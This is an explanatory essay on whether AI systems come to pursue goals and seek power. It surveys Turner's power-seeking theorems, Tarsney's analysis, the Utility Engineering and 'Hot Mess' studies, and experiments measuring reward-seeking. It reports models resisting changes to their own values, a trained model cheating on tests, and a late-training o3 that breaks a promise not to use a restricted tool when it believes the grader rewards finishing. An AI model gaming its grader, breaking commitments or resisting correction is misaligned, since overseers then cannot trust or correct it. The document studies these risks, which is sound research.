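Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, had already tested a comparison of this kind. They described a system as a device if they used a direct rule from inputs to outputs, and as an agent if they used a goal that it was trying to achieve. Starting with equal odds, they applied Bayes' rule:

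P(agent | behavior) = P(behavior | agent) / [P(behavior | agent) + P(behavior | device)].

In their simulation, a triangle moved around a grid that contained walls and four colored balloons. As a device, it could react only to its last move and to whatever was in front of it. As an agent, it wanted to reach one of the balloons but sometimes made mistakes. Their reported probabilities imply these approximate odds:

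| What the triangle did | Better description | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | Device | More than 200 million to 1 |
| Went straight to the magenta balloon | Agent | 900 to 1 |
| Reached the blue balloon in 66 steps, when 36 were enough | Agent | Nearly 100,000 to 1 |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | Device | 12 to 1 |

The results match most people's intuitions, including that an agent can be inefficient and still have a goal. But they depend on which goals the observer considers. Suppose the twitching robot has two possible actions and twitches nine times in a row. If every twitch rate is equally likely beforehand, describing the robot as a device gives this a probability of 1 in 10. Describing it as an agent that wants to twitch, but makes mistakes at an unknown rate, gives the same probability. The robot is then equally likely to be an agent or a device. The circling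 triangle was so clearly a device partly because the observer considered only balloons as possible goals.

Comparing descriptions is therefore a reasonable way to recognize goals about outcomes, but it still requires deciding which goals count. The twitching robot also casts doubt on Shah's suggestion that simple utility functions are particularly likely to produce goal-directed behavior. Its function is very simple, so the suggestion holds only if functions about the robot's own movements are excluded.

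### Why extra resources help

Benson-Tilsen and Soares restricted utility to outcomes from the start. Their model divides the universe into regions and gives the agent a pool of resources, which determine what it can do in each region. The agent's utility is the sum of the values of the regions' final states. The agent is indifferent to a region if all of that region's final states have the same value.

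For example, suppose an agent cares only about how many paperclips are in its factory and is indifferent to a nearby desert. It has 10 units of energy and can make one paperclip with each. If it used 4 of them to build solar panels in the desert, and the panels returned those 4 units and supplied another 6, it could make 16 paperclips instead of 10. Benson-Tilsen and Soares called a plan like this a "cheap lunch", because it needs resources to get started but later returns them.

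They proved that an agent can add a cheap lunch in a region it is indifferent to without lowering its utility, as long as the plan uses only resources the agent isn't using elsewhere. The agent has a reason to do this only if the extra resources make a better plan possible. If the factory had room for only 10 paperclips, the solar panels would be no use.

If people live in the desert, the agent has no reason to spare them unless its utility function gives some value to the state of the desert. Even then it might not spare them, since an agent that valued an undisturbed desert at 3 paperclips would still give it up for 6. In the model, agents trade with others only while trade gets them more than taking what they want by force.

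Benson-Tilsen and Soares's conclusions follow easily from the assumptions that utility depends on final states and that resources never do harm, and they did not claim the mathematics was difficult. We can learn little from the model about a robot that cares about its own movements, or about how many goals benefit from extra resources.

### Counting goals

Alex Turner, then at Oregon State University, tried to answer the second question in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019), written with Smith, Shah and other colleagues. They studied Markov decision processes, models of a world in which the current state and the agent's action determine the probabilities of the next state. A reward function gives each state a number, and an optimal policy collects as much reward as possible over time.

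Suppose a robot at a fork can go left, where it is switched off for good, or right, into a hallway that leads to the library, the kitchen and the garden. If it goes right, it stays in whichever of the three it chooses. The robot cares only about its average reward in the long run, so only the final state matters. There are 24 ways to rank the four final states without ties. Being off comes first in 6 of them, and one of the other three comes first in the remaining 18. Going right is therefore best for three-quarters of the rankings.

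The proof uses symmetry, so it doesn't depend on a particular list of rankings. If a ranking puts being off first, swapping that outcome with the library, the kitchen or the garden produces three rankings in which the robot should go right. Three goals therefore favor going right for every one that favors going left.

Turner and colleagues defined a state's power as the agent's average ability to achieve different goals from there. For a state *s*, the formula is

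Power(*s*) = [(1 − γ) / γ] × average of [*V*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)],

where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much the agent cares about the future, *V*(*s*) is the most reward it can collect starting from *s*, and *R*(*s*) is the reward for already being there. The average covers the reward functions the agent might have, and the first factor converts total reward into reward per step. If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, being off has a power of 1/2. The hallway has a power of 3/4, which is the expected value of the highest of three random numbers.

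This answers Shah's objection more directly than either of the earlier restrictions. Turner accepted that some goals favor being switched off, and showed that they are a minority in environments like this one. The result still depends on what the agent cares about and on the structure of its environment. A robot that cares only about the next state has no general reason to prefer the hallway to being off. If the robot at the fork could choose to be switched off in any of three places, and the observer counted these as different states, the left would have as many final states as the right.

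Real AI systems are rarely optimal, so Turner extended the theory. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) covers any way of making decisions that depends only on the expected utility of outcomes, and many others that designers can redirect by changing a parameter. For example, if the robot at the fork heads for its favorite final state 80 percent of the time and otherwise picks one of the four at random, it will still go right three-quarters of the time across all 24 rankings.

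*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) applies the theory to trained systems and predicts that they will tend to seek power "insofar as learned policies optimize the reward function they were trained on". The theorems do not show how far trained systems meet this condition.

Turner later came to think that his theorems on power-seeking were of very little use for understanding trained AI systems. In *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (2024), he described himself as an expert on "irrelevant counting arguments" and named his two papers on power-seeking as examples. He regretted the thousands of hours he had spent on the theorems, which he blamed on the mistaken idea that reinforcement learning produces systems that try to maximize reward. He argued that in practice reward mainly controls how strongly training adjusts a network after each action.

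He also borrowed an example from Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope to show that counting possible functions is a poor way to predict what training produces. Researchers trained a neural network to add four-digit numbers by giving it a sample of problems. Of the functions that get the sample right, far more get most other problems wrong than get them right. Based on counting alone, one would expect the network to fail on new problems, but it learned to solve them. Training strongly favors some functions over others, and it may favor some goals over others in the same way.

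This is a serious criticism of using the theorems to predict what kind of goals training will produce. It does not affect the robot at the fork, which already plans for a final state. Turner still worried about people turning models into agents and giving them large projects. When a reader asked about training AI for a very long time on tasks that reward outcomes, he agreed that this might well produce broad agency and could be a very bad idea. Byrnes observed in 2026 that developers were by then using a lot of training that rewards outcomes.

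### Is power useful for any goal?

Philosophers questioned the theorems on other grounds. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, reports that J. Dmitri Gallow accepts that some things are useful for most goals but doubts that power is one of them. Gallow also warned against defining "power" in a way that makes it trivially useful, such as the ability to pursue your ends effectively at no cost. David Thorstad argued that the theorems from reinforcement learning do not strongly support fears of catastrophe.

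Tarsney thought there was some truth in the idea and looked for a more general proof. He noted that the earlier theorems relied on special assumptions, such as rewards that add up over time or a universe divided into regions. In his model, an agent makes a series of choices and has a utility function over final outcomes. An observer who knows nothing about its goals treats all outcomes alike, rules out no utility function in advance, and assumes only that the agent cares about something.

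In Tarsney's simplest sense, one position gives an agent more power than another if it offers all the same lotteries and some new ones. He proved that an agent with unknown goals is more likely to choose the more powerful position. If the new lotteries extend the agent's options in every direction, it will almost certainly choose that position, and will accept at least a small loss or risk to reach it. Because of this willingness to accept a loss or risk, the result is not merely a consequence of how power is defined. The result also supports Omohundro's claim about self-preservation, provided that a surviving agent could do nothing and get the same outcomes as if it had been destroyed.

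But most real choices open some possibilities and close others. Tarsney proved that no measure of power can rank every pair of positions and still predict what agents with unknown goals will prefer. His proof works for three or more outcomes. An example with four is a restaurant that serves each customer one of four dishes at random but lets them change the odds. A customer can either remove one dish, which leaves the other three equally likely, or make one dish three times as likely as each of the others.

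| Customer | Expected utility of removing a dish | Expected utility of favoring a dish |
|---|---|---|
| Hates one dish (0) and likes the other three (1) | 1 | 5/6 |
| Loves one dish (1) and dislikes the other three (0) | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The first customer wants to remove a dish and the second wants to favor one. Nobody can predict which option most customers will choose without knowing more about their tastes.

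This problem matters less when an agent has a chance of absolute power, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No expected utility maximizer could prefer any other position, and nearly absolute power is almost as attractive. An AI with a good chance of gaining such power would be tempted to try unless its other prospects were already very good or the attempt had serious downsides. We can predict much less from the theorems in a world with many powerful competitors, where seeking power is risky and means giving up other things.

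Tarsney assumed that the agent maximizes expected utility, though he was skeptical of coherence arguments for that assumption. He offered no evidence that the goals of real AI systems will resemble random ones. Developers choose what to train, and they can train systems not to seek power. His results are therefore most relevant if that training fails in ways nobody can predict.

### Preferences over actions

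Tarsney left open what happens when agents have preferences about their own actions, such as an aversion to seeking power. He suggested that an observer who knows nothing about an agent should consider an aversion to power no more likely than an attraction to it. In May 2026, a LessWrong user called deep argued in *Decision theory doesn't prove that useful strong AIs will doom us all* that developers could create such preferences deliberately and still have useful AI.

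The post's main example is a trading program. Suppose a reference program, A, has profit as its only goal. A second program has a utility function that gives 1 for doing whatever A would do in the same situation and 0 for anything else. This design uses Shah's construction, and the second program will make as much money as A. The designer then adds an exception. If A would do something illegal, the second program gets 1 for making no trade and 0 for anything else.

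The second program buys shares when A would buy them because of a good sales report, but does nothing when A would buy them because someone leaked news of a merger, however large the profit would have been. It maximizes a utility function, and nobody can exploit it into breaking the law. But it is only as safe as the rule, so if A would legally buy up most of a country's computing power to trade better, the second program will do the same.

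The post also argues that an agent can be very capable within narrow limits, as chess programs are. The author expected companies to want such limits, because a malfunctioning agent could lose them data or money. Users of a coding agent may be satisfied if it cares only about the quality of its code.

The author accepted that preferences over actions would make training harder. A trading firm can measure profit every day, while courts may take years to decide whether a trade was legal. One solution is to train a profit maximizer first and then train a second program to copy its acceptable actions, which would take two training runs instead of one. This would not help if the first program was already intelligent enough to be dangerous. A method called MONA does not need this first program. It rewards an AI for its immediate results and for an overseer's approval of its actions, instead of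 for everything that happens later. Overseers may still find it hard to judge a very advanced AI, especially if one of the rules forbids deceiving them.

Competition could also discourage developers from accepting these drawbacks. The author thought leading companies would prefer limited agents as long as they cared about ordinary customers and their reputations, but might abandon the limits in a race to build superintelligence. Some people would deploy unrestricted agents anyway, and the damage would depend on how far ahead of everyone else they were and how well society could defend itself. The author was also unsure how to tell whether an AI would keep its preferences over actions as it became more capable. As a very rough illustration, the post suggests that solving such problems might take an extra trillion dollars and three years, or perhaps ten trillion dollars and ten years.

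## What measurements of trained AI systems show about coherence and goals

Both debates left open the factual question of whether capable systems without a built-in utility function come to behave as if they had one and, if so, whether that function is about outcomes. Large language models are a good test case because developers score the models' answers during training but don't write a utility function into the finished model.

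Researchers have studied three properties of AI models that are easy to confuse: whether a model's choices fit a consistent ranking of outcomes, whether it makes the same mistakes every time, and whether it acts to bring about a particular outcome. A model may have any one of these without the others.

### Consistent choices

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested 23 language models on a list of 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They showed a model two outcomes at a time, asked which it would prefer, and told it to reply only "A" or "B". They repeated the questions, swapped the order of the options, and recorded how often the model chose each outcome.

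They then fitted a utility function to the answers. Because a model may answer the same question differently on different occasions, they assumed that each outcome's utility varies randomly around an average. The probability that a model chooses *x* over *y* is then

P(*x* over *y*) = Φ( [μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)] / √[σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*)] ),

where μ is an outcome's average utility, σ² measures how much that utility varies, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts the result into a probability. Suppose apples, bananas and cherries have average utilities of 2, 1 and 0, and each has a σ² of 0.5. The model will choose apples over bananas 84 percent of the time, and bananas over cherries equally often. It should then choose apples over cherries 98 percent of the time. Researchers can test a fitted utility function by using it to predict comparisons they left out when fitting it.

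These predictions became more accurate as models grew. In the largest models, the probability that preferences among three randomly chosen outcomes formed a circle fell below 1 percent, whereas flipping a coin for each pair would produce a circle 25 percent of the time. Larger models also came closer to following the expected utility formula, in that the utility they gave to a lottery, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing, was closer to the average utility of its outcomes.

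Shah's construction does not guarantee these results, because it relies on describing options very finely, while Mazeika and colleagues gave each outcome the same utility whatever the alternative was. Circular preferences would therefore have produced a poor fit. The results support the prediction, shared by Omohundro, Yudkowsky and Grace, that more capable systems will look more like expected utility maximizers even if nobody designs them that way. The reason is less clear, because larger models also understand the descriptions of outcomes better and might answer any set of questions about them more consistently, including questions about what a typical person would prefer.

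The study is also somewhat relevant to what the AGI builders said about explicit utility functions. Mazeika and colleagues trained probes, simple formulas that estimate a quantity from a neural network's internal activity. The probes could estimate an outcome's utility, and in larger models they were nearly as accurate as the fitted utility function. These models therefore contain information about utilities, but the probes do not show that the models use it when they choose.

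The method can hide unstable choices. Suppose a model always chooses a parrot over a cat when the parrot comes first, but only 40 percent of the time when the parrot comes second. Averaging the two orders gives 70 percent, which looks like a moderate preference for the parrot, but the model's preference reverses with the order. A trader who controlled the order might get the model to pay a fee to swap the animals back and forth.

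Mazeika and colleagues treated the effects of option order as noise and averaged over them. They found that larger models were more consistent across different versions of the same question. Averaging is a reasonable way to estimate a general tendency, but it depends on a judgment that the order of the options should not matter. Someone who counted "a parrot listed first" and "a parrot listed second" as different outcomes could describe the same model as perfectly consistent.

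Preferences can also depend on how someone asks about them. The choices of OpenAI's GPT-4o implied that it would trade about ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. Mazeika and colleagues noted that the same model might deny favoring one country's people if asked outright. They took the pattern of choices as evidence of the model's underlying values, but the denial is also behavior, and it may better predict how the model would act when the issue is explicit.

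The listed outcomes were states of the world, so the fitted utilities were about outcomes from the start. To test whether models valued some outcomes as means to others, the researchers wrote 20 small scenarios. Each had two starting situations that could lead, with different probabilities, to a good or a bad ending. The larger the model, the more the utility of a starting situation reflected where it was likely to lead. The effect disappeared when the researchers made the probabilities unrealistic.

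The researchers also asked open-ended questions, such as which painting a model would save from a fire at the Isabella Stewart Gardner Museum. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 percent of the time. This is the study's best evidence that the utilities guide decisions, but the models only had to name a painting, not act to save it. A model could rank outcomes consistently and still make no effort to bring them about.

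The evidence for basic drives was mixed. Larger models gave lower utilities to futures in which their own preferences had reversed, which resembles Omohundro's prediction that a system will protect its goals. Mazeika and colleagues cautioned that this does not show that current models actively resist changes to their values. The models' utilities correlated moderately with how much non-coercive power an outcome would give an AI, but the correlation was no stronger in larger models. Larger models generally gave lower rankings to outcomes that involved coercive power.

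### Consistent errors

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether advanced AI systems will fail by consistently pursuing the wrong goal or by acting in ways that serve no goal at all. This research, done with Anthropic, tested Anthropic's Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open Qwen3 models. The tasks included science and general knowledge questions, software repairs, and questions about AI safety. For most tasks, the researchers collected at least 30 answers to each question and divided the error into two parts:

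error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the distance between a model's average answer and the right one, and variance is how much its answers scatter around that average. The paper calls the share of the error that comes from variance "error-incoherence".

Suppose a delivery robot is meant to stop at a door. Half the time it stops 1 meter past the door, and half the time 5 meters past. On average it stops 3 meters too far, so its squared bias is 9. Each stop is 2 meters from that average, so the variance is 4 and the total error is 13. Its error-incoherence, the share of the total error that comes from variance, is 4/13, or 31 percent. After more training, the robot stops exactly at the door half the time and 2 meters past it the other half. Its squared bias and variance are now both 1, so its error-incoherence has risen to 50 percent. The robot has become more accurate and more predictable, but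 a larger share of its remaining error comes from inconsistency.

In all the tasks, Hägele and colleagues found that models' errors were more incoherent when the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions usually require more reasoning, which could explain part of this, so the researchers also compared different attempts at the same question. Longer attempts were about as accurate as shorter ones, but their errors were much less consistent.

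The effect of model size depended on the task. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions, but on the hardest questions their errors were less consistent or about the same, and the trend was noisy. The researchers also trained models of different sizes to imitate an optimizer, a procedure that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As these models grew, their bias fell faster than their variance, which suggests that they learned the target sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

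Hägele and colleagues concluded that future AI failures may look like industrial accidents, and that AI is "less likely to exhibit consistent pursuit of a misaligned goal". If they are right, this would support the AGI builders who doubted that a single goal would describe a highly intelligent system. They also argue on theoretical grounds that systems which optimize a fixed objective are a vanishingly small fraction of all possible systems of the same general kind. This counting argument has the weakness that Turner later found in his own work, because training does not choose systems at random.

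The LessWrong post *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* objected that the paper's technical definition of incoherence was uninteresting, and that the paper and its publicity confused it with the ordinary meaning of the word. One of the paper's authors replied in the comments that the term had caused a lot of confusion, and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name. The author agreed that some of the writing had overstated the implications, and said the paper had not studied other kinds of coherence that matter for alignment, such as how few errors a model makes and whether its errors within a single attempt are related.

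This was a fair criticism, because the robot in the example became more incoherent by the paper's measure while getting better at stopping where it should. The revised paper uses the term "error-incoherence" in most places but keeps the prediction about misaligned goals.

Other critics accepted the definition but questioned the conclusions drawn from it. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* argued that something unrelated to the models could plausibly explain the results, so the experiments could not establish the paper's conclusion. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* called the central observation important but argued that the measure combined three kinds of failure with different causes and remedies.

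In the paper's own experiments, Hägele and colleagues reduced inconsistency by averaging several of o4-mini's answers to the same science question. The variance was inversely proportional to the number of answers, so averaging 32 of them removed nearly all of it, while the bias stayed the same. Averaging is harder for actions in the world, because people often can't undo one attempt before making the next. But the result shows that developers can make a system more consistent without changing the model, which is one of the ways Grace expected inconsistency to become rarer.

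### Why the two findings are compatible

Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models were more coherent, while Hägele and colleagues found that they were sometimes less coherent, but the two groups measured different things. Suppose a model always chooses apples over bananas, bananas over cherries, and cherries over apples. No ranking of the fruits fits these choices, but the model's answers never vary, so any errors it makes are pure bias and its error-incoherence is 0.

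A second model chooses apples over bananas 70 percent of the time, bananas over cherries 70 percent of the time, and apples over cherries 85 percent of the time. Its answers vary a lot, but a utility function of the kind Mazeika and colleagues used fits them almost perfectly because it treats the variation as random noise around fixed averages. If apples were the right answer whenever they were offered, much of this model's error would come from variance.

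Neither measure shows whether a system is pursuing a goal. A calculator with a faulty key makes the same mistake every time but has no goal, and a chess player who loses in a different way every game is still trying to win. In the software tasks, Hägele and colleagues recorded which tests a model's code passed. A model that failed different tests on each attempt would have high error-incoherence even if it was trying to fix the same fault every time.

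Measuring bias requires a correct answer to compare against, so Hägele and colleagues mostly used questions with known answers and programs that researchers could test. They acknowledged that finding hidden goals would require other methods. Mazeika and colleagues did not need correct answers, but they could not observe what a model would do to get an outcome it ranked highly. Neither study measured sustained effort toward one result of the kind seen in the Hugging Face break-in.

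### Can behavior reveal a goal?

MacDermott, Fox, Belardinelli and Everitt tried to measure the pursuit of goals directly in *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024). They count a decision as goal-directed toward a utility function to the extent that an observer can predict the decision by assuming that it optimizes that function. *Agents and Devices* used a similar test, which compared goals with direct rules as explanations of behavior. Rajcic and Søgaard describe and criticize the 2024 method in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025).

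Suppose a mouse in a maze reaches a fork, with cheese on the left. If the mouse always turns left, assuming that it wants the cheese predicts its behavior perfectly, and its goal-directedness is at a maximum. If it turns at random, the assumption predicts no better than guessing. A mouse that turns left nine times out of ten is in between, with a score of about 0.53 on a common scale for predictions where guessing scores 0 and perfect prediction scores 1.

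The measure is always relative to a particular utility function, so it does not settle the dispute between Shah and his critics. Shah's twitching robot would get the maximum score for a utility function that rewards twitching.

Rajcic and Søgaard argue that the measure can also confuse having a goal with being able to reach it. In a maze without cheese, every route is equally good for getting cheese, so a mouse that is searching for it looks the same as one that is wandering. They note that later work by Everitt and colleagues partly solves this by first measuring what a model can do in controlled conditions, then checking how fully it uses those abilities on a task.

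It is also hard to say exactly what the goal is. A mouse that turns left may want a particular piece of cheese, any cheese, or anything that would satisfy its hunger, and it may intend to eat the cheese now or hide it for later. Any of these goals would lead it to turn left. Experimenters could test these possibilities by swapping the cheese for bread or moving it to another maze, but Rajcic and Søgaard argue that a goal can always be described more specifically, so some ambiguity will remain.

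Other agents make the measurement harder. If two mice are competing for the cheese and one moves away from it, the other has to work out whether its rival is bluffing or can't smell the cheese well. Each mouse's best move depends on how the other decides. Rajcic and Søgaard point out that the number of calculations grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions, which makes the method impractical for AI systems that deal with people and one another.

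Rajcic and Søgaard also doubted that researchers could avoid these problems by looking inside a system. They trained up to 1,000 simple neural networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained a classifier to identify a network's task from its weights (the numbers that training adjusts). The classifier did no better than chance. They concluded that networks can achieve the same goal in so many ways that the goal leaves no recognizable pattern in the weights. But these networks only sorted data points into categories, which is very different from pursuing a goal. Mazeika and colleagues' task was also easier, because each of their probes read the activity of a single model and did not have to compare separately trained networks.

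Research on real mice gives better support for this view. Rajcic and Søgaard cite a 2024 study by El-Gaby and colleagues, which found brain activity that tracked a mouse's progress through a task. Rajcic and Søgaard take this to mean that the mice didn't need to represent the goal explicitly to reach it. This interpretation fits both the builders' claim that intelligent systems can work without explicit goals and their opponents' reply that such systems can still act as if they had them.

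Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, because a measurement shows only how well a chosen model fits a system. Ngo similarly holds that someone has to decide which features of the world matter before calling behavior coherent. The measurements can still be useful, since a person who can't tell whether a mouse wants cheese or just food can predict that it will turn left. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that such measures may be practical tools in suitable settings.

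### Training and the grader

The mouse experiments suggest that researchers can distinguish two goals that produce the same behavior by changing the situation so that the goals produce different behavior. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), at Apollo Research and OpenAI, did this with language models in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. During reinforcement learning, an automatic grader scores a model's work. A model that tries to do what its developers intend and a model that tries to satisfy the grader will act alike as long as the grader rewards what the developers intended. The researchers therefore changed what models believed about the grader.

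They trained two copies of the same model on invented documents, such as news articles and textbooks. In one set, the grader prefers one of two ways of writing a piece of code, and the developer's leadership prefers the other. In the second set, these preferences are reversed. The researchers did not simply put the information in the model's instructions, because a capable model might disbelieve it or recognize a test. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a summary of the research, defines the result as

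grader gap = rate when the grader favors the behavior − rate when the grader opposes it,

where the other authority always takes the opposite side. Using two opposed copies helps to rule out the possibility that the documents made a behavior more common just by mentioning it.

Højmark and colleagues applied this test to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. In one task, a model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but later needed the tool to finish its work. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

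| Version of o3 | Documents say the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents say the grader rewards honesty | Grader gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version's honesty depended much more on what the model believed the grader wanted. Across 14 coding evaluations, the average tendency to side with the grader also grew during training, although the strength of the trend varied between evaluations. When the documents described a conflict between two other authorities, such as users and the developer's leadership, the gap changed comparatively little, so training had not just made the model more obedient to authority in general.

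The researchers checked the method on models whose tendencies they already knew. One was a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that other researchers had trained to cheat on tests for higher reward. Its average gap was 86 points, against 33 for the ordinary version. They also trained three models, one to please the user, one the grader and one the developer's leadership. On a set of short programming tasks, the method correctly identified which authority each model favored.

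These results are better evidence about goals than a fitted utility function, because anyone could write one after the experiment to match each copy's behavior. Højmark and colleagues changed the model's beliefs, and its behavior changed in the direction they expected, whereas a twitching robot would have gone on twitching. This is good evidence that training can organize a model's behavior around something nobody wrote into it as a goal. It supports Byrnes's expectation that reinforcement learning may make a system care about outcomes, which coherence theorems do not show.

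The evidence that the late version of o3 cared about outcomes is weaker. The model may have been trying to get a high score, or it may have learned a rule to do whatever the grader prefers, which is a preference about its own actions. These two possibilities could lead to very different behavior if the model had a chance to take control of the grader. Højmark and colleagues' definition also covers models that value the grader's approval for its own sake and models that use it to protect some other goal. They add that a model may follow the grader in one kind of task and not in another, so the results do not show that o3 had a single goal across all tasks.

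On December 4, 2026, vigji reported in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* that an attempt to repeat the experiment with Olmo 3 had not reproduced the effect. Olmo 3 is an open model whose developers had published versions from before and after reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers. The result comes from a training course project on one model, so it does not refute the findings about o3, but it suggests that this kind of training is not enough by itself to make a model noticeably more responsive to its grader.

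### Why varied training might favor reward-seeking

Training can make a tendency more common even if nobody rewards it directly. Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at a task, and in 20 of them it tries to work out what the grader will check. Of those 20 attempts, 12 succeed, compared with 32 of the other 80. If the next version of the model imitates only the 44 successful attempts, the tendency will appear in 12 out of 44, or 27 percent, up from 20 percent.

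The Price equation, which comes from evolutionary biology, describes this kind of change. In its simplest form,

change in frequency = covariance of trait and reward / average reward.

Covariance measures how strongly two things vary together. In the example it is 0.032 and the average reward is 0.44, so the equation gives an increase of about 7 percentage points. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tested the equation on a small artificial system in which a trait was correlated with good actions but had no effect on the reward. The trait spread when the correlation was positive and became rarer when it was negative, and the equation's predictions closely matched these changes. The study then applied the same method to small language models.

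*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, December 3, 2026) introduces a mathematical framework for measuring the pressures that make traits more or less common during reinforcement learning. The researchers tested it on several training setups and models. They want to identify the pressures that spread misaligned traits so that developers can address the causes.

Variety in training may be one such pressure. *Physics of RL* used a toy mathematical model to study when training should favor reward-seeking over habits that earn reward without reasoning about it. It hypothesizes that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely.

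A simple case shows why this might happen. Suppose developers can run only 1,000 training attempts. A habit that works on only one task can earn reward in all 1,000 if every attempt uses that task, but in only 100 if the attempts are split evenly across ten tasks. A strategy of working out what the grader rewards can earn reward in all 1,000 either way.

In the toy model, reward-seeking can come to dominate even if it is very rare at the start, as long as training is varied enough. The variety required follows a power law, so each time the starting frequency of reward-seeking falls tenfold, the required variety grows by a roughly constant factor.

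Grace had argued that selection pushes systems toward stronger goals but did not know how strongly. This research offers a way to measure such pressures, though so far only for particular traits, not for coherence as a whole. It also gives some support to the idea that varied training favors systems that respond to the likely results of their actions over systems that follow fixed habits.

Varied training could instead favor working out what people want and doing it, because that strategy, like reward-seeking, applies to many tasks. The two strategies earn different rewards only when the grader makes mistakes or rewards something people did not intend. Adding tasks whose graders share the same flaw would therefore favor reward-seeking, while adding tasks with accurate graders would favor neither strategy.
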